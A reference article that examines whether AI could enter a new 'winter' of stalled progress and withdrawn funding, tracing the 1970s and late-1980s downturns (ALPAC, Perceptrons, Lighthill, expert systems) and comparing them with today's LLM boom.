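# The "bitter winter" hypothesis: could AI enter a period of stalled progress and disillusionment?

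## What an AI winter is and what the hypothesis claims

An AI winter is a period of years in which funding for artificial intelligence (AI) research, and interest in it, fall sharply. The field is usually said to have had two. *The prospect of an AI winter*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives 1974 to 1980 as the traditional dates of the first, and the second began in the late 1980s. The bitter winter hypothesis is that the theory and methods behind today's AI systems cannot deliver what their makers have promised, and that the disappointment will lead to a new winter. "Bitter winter" is not a standard term in the field, though versions of the claim are common.

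Writers differ over what marks a winter. *Ten Years after ImageNet* (2022) uses the term for periods of "disillusionment and scarce research funding". In AIhub's *Can we avoid another AI winter* (2020), a conversation among researchers, one participant assumed that some projects would fail and give AI a bad name, but said the "serious bio-marker" would be government funding starting to dry up. AI's poor reputation can also affect how researchers present themselves. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, recalls in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) that when she finished her doctorate in 1990, she was advised to leave the words "artificial intelligence" off her job applications. Counting the people in the field can lead to a different conclusion about whether a winter occurred. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, a column in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh argues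 that the AI community grew steadily through the 1970s. Private companies now lead AI investment in the United States and Europe, so a marker based only on government grants would miss most of the funding that would have to fall in a new winter.

### The panel of 1984

The term "AI winter" goes back at least to a panel at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence in Austin, Texas, which AI Magazine published as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). Drew McDermott of Yale opened the panel by describing a worst case set five years ahead. In it, the Pentagon's Strategic Computing Initiative collapses because its autonomous vehicles fail, and Japan's government drops its "fifth generation" computer project. Every start-up goes under, the large companies lose interest, and nobody can get money for anything connected with AI. Researchers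 hurriedly rename their projects. McDermott said that "some" called this condition the AI Winter, so the name was already in use. He thought neither the worst case nor a milder version very likely.

*AI Winter* (2021), an encyclopedia entry, credits the term to Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank, as does Sparks (2024) in *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown*, on the website of Georgetown University's law school. Other later accounts pair Schank with John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University. Minsky, however, was not on the panel. Schank was, and he did give a warning, but John McDermott argued against one.

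The encyclopedia entry also repeats AI researcher Daniel Crevier's well-known description of how a winter spreads, in which cynicism starts among researchers, moves to the mass media and ends with the funding bodies. The printed discussion doesn't include that sequence. Schank called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant" and worried about big business instead. He said large companies were setting up AI groups staffed by people with hardly any training in the field. He feared that the groups would disappoint and that company presidents would then complain to officials at the level of the Secretary of Defense, who had power over research money.

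John McDermott doubted that disappointment would lead funders to stop paying. He said outsiders might wrongly expect that AI systems could do almost any task, that a day's tutorial was enough to build one, that every project would succeed, and that a finished system would never err. In each case, he thought, those who were disappointed would end up better informed and keep paying. An audience member objected that the companies spending the most money did have high expectations. Other panellists expected something milder than a winter. Ron Ohlander of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, predicted a "shakeout" among AI companies but expected government funding to remain intact. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University spoke of an "AI dusk" in which the bubble shrinks without bursting.

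So the panel left open whether disappointment leads to withdrawal of money at all, and the present hypothesis depends on the answer.

### What "current methods" means

Most leading AI systems today are built around a large language model (LLM). An LLM is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Developers first train it to predict text. The network assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the one that actually came next. After a vast number of these adjustments, developers refine the model by reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, often ones a computer can check, such as solving mathematics problems or writing programs, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely.

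Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Scaling means improving a model with more compute, data and parameters instead of new ideas.

Graziani (2026), in *The Coming AI Winter*, describes AI as statistical learning in three steps. The system approximates the distribution its data came from, finds a good rule for choosing among decisions, and applies both to new data. A decision here can be a weather forecast, a label on a picture or a reply to a question. Graziani expects a winter, but he also stresses how powerful this simple scheme becomes on modern computers. The description alone does little to settle whether a winter is coming, because someone who expects none could accept all of it and still ask which useful tasks such a system can't do.

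### The four links

Sparks stated the hypothesis in November 2024, arguing that the industry must make neural networks fundamentally better, not just bigger, or face a "Third AI Winter". The hypothesis relies on a feedback loop in which hype attracts investment, investment pays for advances, and advances create more hype. The loop reverses when the technology reaches its limits.

The hypothesis can be split into four claims. *Insufficiency*: current methods cannot deliver what developers have promised, however far they are scaled. *Stall*: capabilities therefore stop improving quickly. *Disillusionment*: customers, investors and governments lose confidence. *Withdrawal*: money and people leave the field and stay away for years. The hypothesis requires all four. Someone who gave each claim a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would give all four together a chance of about 24% (0.7⁴).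 The 70% is an invented figure, and the result excludes winters with other causes.

Each claim in this chain can be true even if the next is false. Suppose that no LLM can ever learn an unfamiliar job by doing it, as a new employee does over a year. Developers might still spend a decade extending LLMs from drafting letters to auditing accounts to designing machine parts, and every measure of capability would climb throughout. Current methods would then be insufficient, but progress would not have stalled. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* covers a survey in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought scaled-up LLMs unlikely or very unlikely to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the article defines as machines that learn as effectively as humans or better. But a product can fall far short of AGI and still earn back its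 cost.

*The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) finds that the dominant approaches before past winters had limits that mathematicians can state exactly, and treats those limits as necessary but not sufficient for the downturns. The paper also distinguishes several ways a type of model can fall short. A model may be able to represent a solution that no efficient training procedure can find. It may train well but have no useful guarantee about new cases, or have guarantees that hold only at sizes nobody can build. Saying that current methods are "insufficient" is vague unless one specifies the kind of failure.

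If large language models (LLMs) prove insufficient for general AI, progress would stall mostly for lack of a substitute. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that the large Western companies' focus on LLMs has overshadowed other routes to general AI, and that these companies may struggle to change course quickly if LLMs fall short.

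Progress could stall without causing disillusionment. If models stopped improving in 2027, a hospital group whose AI system saves each nurse an hour of paperwork a day might still renew its contract, because the hour would be worth the same as before. Disillusionment could also occur without a withdrawal of investment. Most managers might tell a survey that AI was oversold while three cloud companies kept building data centres because each feared the other two. In the 1984 discussion, Ohlander described something similar from his years at a US Navy systems command. Every computing project he looked at had trouble and many failed, yet the government kept buying because there were also "key successes".

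Disillusionment can also occur without a stall in progress. A company's shares might fall by half after it misses a revenue target, in the same month that it releases a model that makes half as many errors as the last. The autumn of 2026 may be a real example. In *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage*, Cahn (2026), an early-stage investor and therefore an interested party, wrote on 30 November that AI shares were crashing while capabilities were "jumping upwards". He blamed the crash on unsustainable capital expenditure, meaning company spending on lasting assets such as data centres and chips. Part of his evidence for progress was a private demonstration of AI doing hardware engineering, which outsiders cannot check.

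In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of LLMs, makes an argument that doesn't require progress to stall either. He writes that models may be improving, but still not fast enough to justify the trillions being spent on them. On this view, confidence depends on how progress compares with spending, so it could fall even while models improve steadily if spending rises faster.

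A shortage of money can also cause a stall. *What happens if we have another AI winter*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a calculation by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. The biggest training run of 2020 cost perhaps $3 million to $5 million, and over the next five years the cost rose roughly three hundredfold. The same rise again would mean a $500 billion run in 2030, which he thinks technology companies could not afford. Unless AI has transformed the economy by then, he expects "a bit of an AI winter". The methods might still have worked if someone could have paid for more compute, so a stall is only weak evidence that they are insufficient until a shortage of money has been ruled out.

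### What a winter is not

A market correction is a fall in the price of AI companies. It becomes a winter only if spending on AI itself then drops and stays low. Stringham (2026), in *Investor skepticism won’t end the AI era. It will fix it*, interprets the mood of November 2026 as a correction. He cites a Bank of America survey in which a record net 38% of fund managers said that companies were overinvesting in AI, and 52% expected at least one of the biggest AI infrastructure suppliers to announce lower spending within six months. Stringham makes his living helping companies adopt AI, and the survey measured expectations of cuts, not actual cuts. NDTV Profit's *The AI Trade is Done* (2026), which reports that the average specialist AI share is down 53%, predicts that funding will dry up in 2027. If that happens, the correction will start to look like a winter.

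Some milder outcomes fit neither word. Realtid's Swedish article *”Blaskig vinter” nästa anhalt för AI* forecasts a "slushy winter". In it, the AI researcher Pontus Wärnestål expects customers to demand results, many projects to lose their funding and the smaller suppliers to disappear, while a few platforms survive.

A plateau in one method is narrower than a stall. Most of the reports behind Sparks's article described such a plateau, with insiders saying that ever larger datasets were yielding smaller gains. If developers can get the same improvement from reinforcement learning, or by letting a model work longer on each problem, users won't notice. In *Forget Summer and Winter. AI progress is more like a boat trip*, Tom Bewley, then a doctoral student at the University of Bristol, goes further and rejects the seasonal image altogether. He compares research to a river with fast narrow channels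 and broad stretches that look slow, though the water there may be moving just as quickly. He argues that theoretical progress does not depend on outside excitement. This is more convincing for pencil-and-paper ideas than for experiments on the largest models, which need heavy funding. Marcus relays a report that one recent family of models cost $10 billion to develop.

A deliberate slowdown happens when companies or governments hold AI back, usually because they think it is dangerous. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The prospect of an AI winter* would call tight restrictions on AI research "a kind of AI winter". In both cases, fewer models appear and measured progress slows. But the motive for a deliberate slowdown is nearly the opposite of disillusionment, because people restrain a technology when they believe it works.

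### Tests for each link

The tests below are this reference's own.

| Link | Would support it | Would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficiency | On some commercially important kind of task, success stays flat over several generations of models despite large increases in training compute | Scaled-up versions of the same methods master tasks that critics had named in advance as out of reach |
| Stall | The best results on several independent measures rise far more slowly over two years than over the two years before | Results keep rising at the earlier rate on fresh tests that developers could not have trained on |
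| Disillusionment | Paying customers cancel or shrink their contracts and give poor results as the reason | Renewals and paid use grow while share prices fall |
| Withdrawal | Spending on AI research and data centres halves and stays down for at least two years, while researchers move to other fields | Spending keeps growing, or recovers within a year, after a market crash |

A flat score near 100% shows only that a test has become too easy, so evidence of a stall has to come from tests on which scores can still rise. Periods in which developers held back finished models for safety reasons should not count towards a stall either.

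The threshold for withdrawal is a judgement call. In the comments on *The prospect of an AI winter*, a writer who had used a fall of at least 50% in investment as a yardstick conceded that it also covers events that are not winters. For that reason, the definition used here also requires the fall to last.

The bitter winter hypothesis also depends on timing. If spending halved in 2027 while models kept improving at their old pace, an AI winter might well have begun, but the hypothesis would be wrong about its cause.

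## Evidence from the downturns of the 1970s and the late 1980s

The two downturns usually called AI winters are the only cases with a known outcome against which to check the four links. Both were more complicated than the familiar account, in which researchers promised thinking machines, failed to build them and lost their funding. In the 1960s and 1970s, several funders cut different kinds of work for different reasons, and historians disagree about whether the field as a whole shrank. The evidence for the downturn of the late 1980s is much stronger, but cheaper computers and federal budget cuts caused part of it.

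### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

In January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated a small set of Russian sentences into readable English sentences such as "TNT is produced from coal." The Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the CIA then funded about a decade of research, mostly on automatic translation of Russian documents. Worried by the lack of progress, they set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) in 1964 under John R. Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories.

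ALPAC (1966) found no system that could translate general scientific text without human help. The committee printed four systems' translations of the same Russian article on space biology, one of which translated "guinea pigs" as "maritime piglets". In a physics reading test cited in the report, people who read raw machine translation were 21% slower than people who read human translation, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Even after human editors had corrected the machine's output, comprehension was 13% lower. When the Georgetown project tried this kind of editing in 1962, the process took slightly longer than ordinary translation and cost more.

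The committee also pointed out that the 1954 sentences read better than the new samples, which makes it look as if the field had gone backwards. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, considers this comparison perhaps a major flaw in the committee's method. The new systems, some still experimental, were handling text they hadn't been prepared for, while the 1954 program only had to handle the sentences it was built for. So the samples are good evidence that machine translation was poor in 1964, but weak evidence that it had stopped improving.

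ALPAC doubted the demand for machine translation as much as the technology. One government translation service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. The committee saw "no emergency in the field of translation", and said it might have taken a different view if there had been a pressing need for the machines. If human translators had been scarce, machine translations might have been worth buying even if they were worse than a human's.

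*Automatic Language Processing and Computational Linguistics*, a chapter of the committee's report from National Academies Press, put federal spending on machine translation and related subjects at some $20 million over ten years, more than the government spent on translation itself in a year. Hutchins thinks the total was closer to $12 million or $13 million. The larger figure includes nearly $1.4 million for linguistic research that few people then connected with machine translation, and the armed forces seem to have spent much of their share on computer equipment.

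By Hutchins's account, the report ended substantial American funding for some twenty years, and an interest in machine translation became "almost shameful". But projects at Harvard, Michigan and Washington had ended before the report came out, and Georgetown had received no money since 1963. Others continued after the report, at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975. The committee had not asked for research on language to stop, and Pierce urged the NSF to fund computational linguistics on a fairly large scale because small experiments had misled people before.

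Work on machine translation continued in Europe and Japan, and by the early 1990s the Pentagon's research agency was funding it again. Earlier systems had relied on rules that people wrote by hand, but in the late 1980s IBM began to translate using statistics drawn from large collections of text.

### What "Perceptrons" proved

Neural networks lost their standing in AI at about the same time. In the late 1950s, Frank Rosenblatt had built the Mark I Perceptron, an image-recognition machine, with US military funding. *Between the Booms*, another of Thomas Haigh's history columns in Communications of the ACM, describes a 400-pixel camera that fed a layer of 512 adjustable weights and eight outputs. A weight is a number that sets how strongly one signal influences the next, and training adjusted the weights until the outputs fitted the examples.

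In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a machine with a single layer of adjustable weights can recognise only a limited range of patterns. The standard example of a function it cannot compute is "exclusive or" (XOR), which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise.

Call the inputs x₁ and x₂. A single-layer unit multiplies them by weights w₁ and w₂, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total is greater than a threshold t. To compute XOR, it has to meet four conditions:

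- Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so 0 ≤ t.
- Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so w₁ > t.
- Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so w₂ > t.
- Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ t.

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Because t is zero or more, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ > t, which contradicts the fourth condition. No choice of weights works, so more training data or compute cannot help. The same argument shows that a unit cannot detect whether an odd number of its inputs are 1, however many inputs it has, because holding all but two at 0 leaves XOR.

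A network with one extra layer can compute XOR. Let unit A output 1 when x₁ + x₂ > 0.5, meaning at least one input is 1, and let unit B output 1 when x₁ + x₂ > 1.5, meaning both are. A final unit that outputs 1 when A − B > 0.5 then gives the correct answer in all four cases. The proof holds only when the inputs connect directly to the output unit, so it doesn't apply to a network with a hidden layer such as A and B.

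Multilayer networks could already represent XOR in 1969, but researchers lacked a good way to train them. In a single-layer network, an algorithm can directly identify which weights pushed the output the wrong way. Hidden layers make this harder because an input reaches the output by several routes, so it is unclear which weights caused a mistake. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams publicised a solution called backpropagation. It replaces the hard threshold with a smooth curve, so that a tiny change in any weight makes a tiny, calculable change in the error. The algorithm then works backwards from the output, layer by layer, to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts them all.

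The book greatly affected AI, but more money and people moved within the field than left it. Researchers turned to symbolic programs, which manipulate statements according to explicit rules, an approach Minsky himself supported. By the 1980s the main AI textbooks no longer covered neural networks, except occasionally to dismiss them, but engineers and psychologists kept working on them. In 1996 a commercial cheque-reading machine began using a neural network from Bell Labs to recognise handwritten digits.

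### The Lighthill report and American defence money

Symbolic AI researchers also made predictions that failed. According to Technology's Stories, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the field's founders, predicted in the late 1950s that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new theorem. In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be technically able to take over every human function in organisations in much less than 25 years.

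In 1972, Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician from outside the field, to assess AI. He spent two months on his survey, which the council published early in 1973 with comments from other researchers in Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues' *Lighthill Report* (1973). Lighthill saw respectable but disappointing results in two areas, industrial automation and computer models of the brain. He was much harsher about a third, "building robots", which was supposed to unite the other two in a single science of machine intelligence.

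Lighthill's main technical argument concerned the "combinatorial explosion". A program with ten possible actions at each step has ten billion sequences to consider after ten steps, and a computer a thousand times faster can look only three steps further ahead. He found that programs escaped this problem only when their developers had stored a great deal of human knowledge about one narrow subject. His best example of success was Dendral, a program that worked out the structure of chemical compounds.

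Lighthill's independence is open to question. Edinburgh, home of Donald Michie's AI laboratory, was pressing for an expensive American computer. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, Haigh writes that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing Michie's funding. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, concludes more mildly that the council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer. The Royal Society (2025), drawing on Agar's paper, says that the council was concerned about costs and that Lighthill's conclusions were clear however much the steer influenced him. John McCarthy, who had his own stake in the matter as head of Stanford's AI laboratory, noted in *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field and listed the people he had consulted without citing specific papers.

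An overview in the online edition of the *Lighthill Report* describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among Britain's academic establishment, lasting almost a decade. The next major British effort grew out of a meeting in September 1982 and became part of the government's Alvey programme. Lighthill was right about many of the methods he reviewed, but his predictions were less reliable. He thought recognising handwritten characters looked "completely out of reach", but 23 years after his report came out, the Bell Labs system was reading handwritten digits on cheques, using a method that AI researchers had largely given up. Evidence that today's methods are insufficient likewise could not show how soon someone will find a better one.

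In the United States, the most important change came from Congress and had little to do with Lighthill. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) reportedly spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world put together, mostly at MIT and Stanford. It gave the money without formal competitive review and without demanding specific results. During the Vietnam War, Congress worried that the military had too much power over university research, and it barred ARPA from funding work without a direct military purpose. Haigh dates this to 1973, though the best-known restriction on defence research, the Mansfield Amendment, dates from 1969. The agency became DARPA, adding "Defense" to its name, and attached more conditions to its grants. Such a law would have threatened basic AI research even if the research had been going well.

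### The dispute over the 1970s

The usual account treats these events as one winter, from 1974 to 1980. Haigh tested it with membership figures and phrase counts. SIGART, the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), had 1,241 members when the Lighthill report appeared in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, after what should have been the worst five years, it had 3,500. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978, so AI was also growing faster than computing as a whole. The phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common from 1970 to 1980 in a large collection of English texts analyzed by Google. The main international AI conference also drew nearly 1,000 people in 1977.

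Defenders of the standard story can reply that these numbers measure interest, not money. People could join SIGART without a grant or a laboratory. Published mentions of AI include attacks on it, and several books criticising AI's promises came out in this period. Because American funding was so concentrated, a few large laboratories could have lost much of the field's money while thousands of people elsewhere were taking an interest in AI. SRI, a research institute in California, did lose ARPA's support for its robot project. Haigh accepts that a slowdown in defence funding would have hurt the best-known sites most, and suggests that this shaped how the period is remembered, because people from those sites wrote the memoirs and gave the keynote speeches.

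Haigh's evidence is strong enough to reject a general collapse of interest. It does not show that total funding held steady, and he presents it as a first step. Because a winter requires a fall in both interest and funding, the 1970s were not a winter for the field as a whole. Machine translation in the United States and AI research in Britain each came much closer to one.

### Expert systems

The expert systems industry was based on Lighthill's observation that programs did well when they contained detailed knowledge of one subject. An expert system stores a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules, and a separate program called an inference engine applies them. The engine can reason forwards from known facts to a conclusion, or backwards from a suspected conclusion to the facts that would support it. Mycin, an expert system developed at Stanford, diagnosed blood infections. To build such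 systems, "knowledge engineers" interviewed experts, wrote rules and ran test cases. They traced each mistake to the rules that caused it, then went back to the experts. Edward Feigenbaum, who led the Stanford work, said that a system with a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a highly skilled professional.

The best-known commercial success was XCON, which turned customers' orders for Digital Equipment Corporation's VAX computers into lists of parts to assemble. According to *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, the first version had 480 rules, and the company said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Other large companies set up AI groups. Senator (2026) compares the 1980s boom with the present one in *Implications for AI Research* and puts commercial investment at about $1 billion in 1985.

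The savings may have been real, but they were hard to repeat. Expert systems were brittle, meaning they became unreliable at the edge of what their rules covered. They had no common sense and handled uncertain information badly. Because they couldn't learn, people had to update them whenever the world changed. A new Digital computer, for example, could make some of XCON's rules out of date. By 1989 Digital had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. Companies that had hoped to replace scarce experts had to hire AI specialists, and few could afford as many as Digital, especially since the boom had driven up specialists' wages.

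Some systems worked but made little difference. Senator points out that diagnosis is a small part of a doctor's job, so automating it did not save doctors much time. Some companies sold "shells", which were expert systems without any rules, but customers wanted a finished product, and filling the shell with knowledge was the expensive part.

Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both began as bold ideas that people doubted, and start-ups close to universities sold both in the same period. Databases became standard in business and made Oracle one of the world's most successful companies. Unlike expert systems, they could be used by ordinary companies without a team of specialists. The comparison suggests that hype alone did not cause expert systems to fail.

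The Cyc project tested whether more knowledge would fix the brittleness. Its leader, Doug Lenat, thought a machine needed a huge store of everyday facts before it could learn by reading, and estimated that writing them down would take about 2,000 person-years. By Haigh's account, an industrial consortium gave him 400 researchers and more than $500 million from 1983 onwards. Cyc now has 30 million rules, but it has not become the machine Lenat hoped for. This is the closest historical parallel to a failure of scaling, because the developers greatly expanded the store of rules and still did not get the result they wanted. However, they added facts by hand, which is much harder to scale than automatic training.

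### The downturn after 1987

Most AI programmers used the language Lisp, which ran slowly on ordinary machines. Symbolics, Lisp Machines Incorporated and Texas Instruments sold specialised workstations that ran it quickly and came with sophisticated programming tools. The market for these machines collapsed in 1987. Sun and Apollo were selling general-purpose workstations to far more customers, and the specialised makers could not match them on price or performance. The collapse ruined hardware companies, but it did not show that AI software had got worse, since customers could now run expert systems on cheaper workstations and eventually on personal computers.

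Governments had put large sums into the boom, partly out of fear of each other. Japan launched its ten-year Fifth Generation project in 1982 to build computers that people could talk to in ordinary language. Feigenbaum warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing as it had in television manufacturing, and called for a national programme on the scale of the space shuttle. Britain started the Alvey programme, and Europe started one called ESPRIT. The Fifth Generation project ran until 1992 without producing the computers it was meant to build. Japan's government did not abandon it at the first disappointment, although the worst case described at the 1984 panel had supposed that it would.

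DARPA responded in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which it promoted to Congress by promising military uses, including self-driving vehicles. Haigh says the programme assumed that existing methods in expert systems, vision and language would be ready for large-scale use once hardware improved. Speech recognition made good progress, but other projects fell short. DARPA abandoned its flagship vehicle at the end of 1987 and then shifted its computing funds towards high-performance numerical calculation. The Reagan administration's budget cuts contributed to the programme's decline, so the decline is not a reliable measure of how disappointed DARPA was with AI.

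Private investors also stopped funding start-ups as sales fell. *Comments on Martin Lam's article*, from a later British exchange about the Lighthill report, cites a Wall Street Journal headline of July 1990: "Bright Outlook in US yields to Slow Growth, Big Cutbacks". Even then, the headline described an industry that was still growing, though slowly. Haigh reports that attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s. Grants became harder to get, and doctoral students and junior researchers had fewer openings.

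The length of the winter depends on what one counts. Senator dates its end to the mid-1990s, while Haigh describes a slump of two decades. Its effects were also uneven. Haigh found no sign that universities dropped AI courses or that many established professors left for other fields. In South Korea, AI publications and funding rose throughout the late 1980s and early 1990s. Senator counted 30 papers in 1989 at a conference that accepted only working applications. The number fell to 16 by 1993 and stayed between 16 and 18 until 1996. Some of the technology survived under other names, such as "business logic", and Oracle built rule processing into its databases.

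Survival of this kind is one reason Galanos (2023), in the doctoral thesis *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, finds the idea of AI winters misleading. AI is a bundle of applications, many of which keep developing when trust and funding fall, and the seasonal metaphor wrongly implies that such falls must recur. Drawing on historical documents and interviews with 25 British specialists, Galanos also treats the promises made for AI as partly a response to available funding. Many of the specialists admitted that they often exaggerated slightly to win grants. The interviews date from 2017 to 2019, so they cannot show how researchers behaved in 1983. But the boom of the 1980s fits the pattern, since fear of Japan led governments to spend more on AI, and DARPA then had to promise Congress military results. If funding leads to promises as well as resulting from them, a large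 boom will tend to raise expectations beyond what researchers would otherwise have claimed.

### Senator's comparison with large language models

Senator asks what happened to expert systems, an earlier AI technology, once people understood their limits. He sets aside whether LLMs can reason or reach AGI. He finds several similarities between the expert-system and LLM booms. A single technology dominates research in both. At the 1980 conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, eight papers had "expert" or "expert system" in their titles. The conference's count of titles mentioning LLMs rose from one in 2022 to 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025. Practical use also trailed research in both booms, and reports of working LLM applications first appeared at the association's applications conference in 2025.

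He also sees both technologies as ways of capturing human knowledge, and both created a demand for special hardware. In the 1980s, developers often started with the technology and then looked for a problem to solve with it, and he thinks today's developers should avoid this. He sees a possible warning sign in an MIT project's claim that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing.

The most important technical difference between expert systems and LLMs is probably how they acquire knowledge. Engineers wrote an expert system's rules one at a time, and that labour was its largest cost. An LLM learns from text during training, which gives it far wider coverage and removes the need to interview experts. But training also introduces errors that nobody has checked, and people cannot read a network's parameters as they could read a list of rules. LLMs therefore avoid the cost of writing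 rules by hand, though a customer may still have to pay people to check the output.

The hardware market is also different now. Small firms made Lisp machines in small numbers, mainly for research laboratories, and cheaper general-purpose computers from Sun and Apollo ruined them. Some of the world's richest companies now make AI chips and build them into the same data centres that run other software, so a cheaper general-purpose computer is less likely to ruin the suppliers. Investment is also much larger. Senator cites a figure of more than $252 billion for corporate AI investment in 2024.

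The current boom also differs from that of the 1980s in its source of funding. Public money played a large part in the 1980s boom, which Haigh calls a government-funded bubble, although companies also spent heavily. Private companies now supply most of the money, so no single agency can end the boom by cancelling a programme, as DARPA could. But private investors can all lose confidence in the same month, and no ten-year plan obliges them to keep investing.

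The present boom also has more revenue and users than the expert-system boom had. Expert-system companies sold mostly to large organisations that could employ specialists, whereas anyone with a phone can use a chatbot. The leading developers now earn billions of dollars a year from subscriptions and business customers. If investment in new models fell by half, this income could keep existing products running and pay for some research, but it might not cover the cost of building the next generation. This makes a complete collapse less likely, though spending could still fall for a long time.

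Senator describes three ways a boom can end. In disillusionment, which he thinks happened to expert systems, the technology fails to meet expectations and funding dries up. In realism, the bubble deflates slowly and the technology becomes one component among many. In "explosion", the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world, as the internet did. He thinks realism is far more likely for LLMs, and admits that he hopes for it.

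### What two cases can show about a third

Counting past booms and busts provides very little evidence about whether another bust will follow. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from a few trials, the chance of another bust is (busts + 1) ÷ (booms + 2). If both earlier booms ended in a winter, the estimate is 75%. If Haigh is right that the first did not, it is 50%, the same as the estimate with no history at all. The rule also assumes that the booms are alike, which is doubtful given the differences Senator describes.

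A more useful question is which links operated in each episode. The table omits *Perceptrons* because the book mainly moved effort from one approach to another.

| Episode | Insufficiency | Stall | Disillusionment | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US machine translation, 1966 | Clear, for the methods of the time | Possible, but poorly measured | Strong among sponsors | About twenty years |
| British AI, 1973 | Clear for general-purpose methods | Partial | Strong, though the funder steered the review | Almost a decade |
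| US defence funding, early 1970s | Not the main cause | Not the main cause | Secondary to politics | Concentrated at a few laboratories |
| Expert systems, late 1980s | Clear: brittle and costly to maintain | Uneven, since speech recognition advanced | Strong among customers and investors | At least several years, perhaps two decades |

Machine translation comes closest to the full chain from stalled progress through disillusionment to withdrawn funding, but it was only one branch of AI, and human translators were a cheap alternative. In Britain, the damage came mainly from disillusionment at a single funding body, which may have wanted a negative assessment before it asked for one. In the United States, a political decision started the withdrawal of defence funding, which shows that withdrawal can begin without stalled progress or disillusionment. Customers abandoned expert systems mainly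 because the systems cost too much to maintain for what they did, without waiting for a measured slowdown in progress.

Of the steps in the bitter winter hypothesis, a stall in progress therefore has the least support from the two downturns. That weakens the hypothesis as a description of how past winters happened. It also counts against the view that rising test scores make a winter impossible, because XCON was saving its owner money while the market for other expert systems was failing.

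According to Haigh, early AI was so vulnerable to its funders' decisions because a few laboratories did most of the work, needed very expensive computers, and had few products to sell. Today's AI industry is still concentrated and needs more expensive computers than ever. It does have products to sell, so its vulnerability now depends largely on whether customers find them worth the price.

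## Theoretical arguments over whether current methods are enough

"AI theory is insufficient" can mean either that nobody knows why today's neural networks work as well as they do, or that current methods lack something general intelligence requires, much as a single-layer perceptron cannot compute XOR. The bitter winter hypothesis depends on the second claim, the insufficiency link. Few researchers dispute the first, but it supports the hypothesis only if methods that nobody can explain tend to stop improving.

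### Progress without explanation

Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, has no unified theory. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) predicts that one will emerge, partly because researchers can record every weight and every error during training. But it acknowledges that people still find training methods largely by trial and error, and that theory has little effect on everyday practice.

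In December 2017, Ali Rahimi compared machine learning to alchemy in an award talk at NIPS, a leading conference in the field. *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017) explained that "alchemy" meant a way of working that produces practical results, and that the talk was intended to open a conversation about the growing gap between success and understanding. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, called the comparison "insulting" and "wrong" (Synced, 2017). Rahimi replied in *Response to Yann LeCun* that he wanted simple experiments and simple theorems that researchers could use to explain their insights to each other, and that mathematics for its own sake would not help.

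In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun pointed out that the telescope came before the theory of optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. He also blamed the demand for theory for leading researchers to abandon neural networks for more than ten years. Nothing guaranteed that training would settle on a good answer, so they turned to methods they could prove things about. LeCun was hardly neutral, since he had worked on neural networks himself, but *Ten Years after ImageNet* similarly reports that researchers preferred more rigorous methods until a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a large margin in 2012. The lack of theory did slow neural networks down, because it made researchers distrust a method that worked.

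Developers also waste compute through ignorance. They can usually afford to train their largest model only once, so they choose its size with rules fitted to smaller models. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), found that large models needed far more text than this advice implied. They predicted that the compute that trained the existing model Gopher would have been better used on a model a quarter of the size trained on four times as much text. They trained that model, Chinchilla, and it outperformed Gopher. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the earlier advice was wrong because the OpenAI team had extrapolated from the early stages of training.

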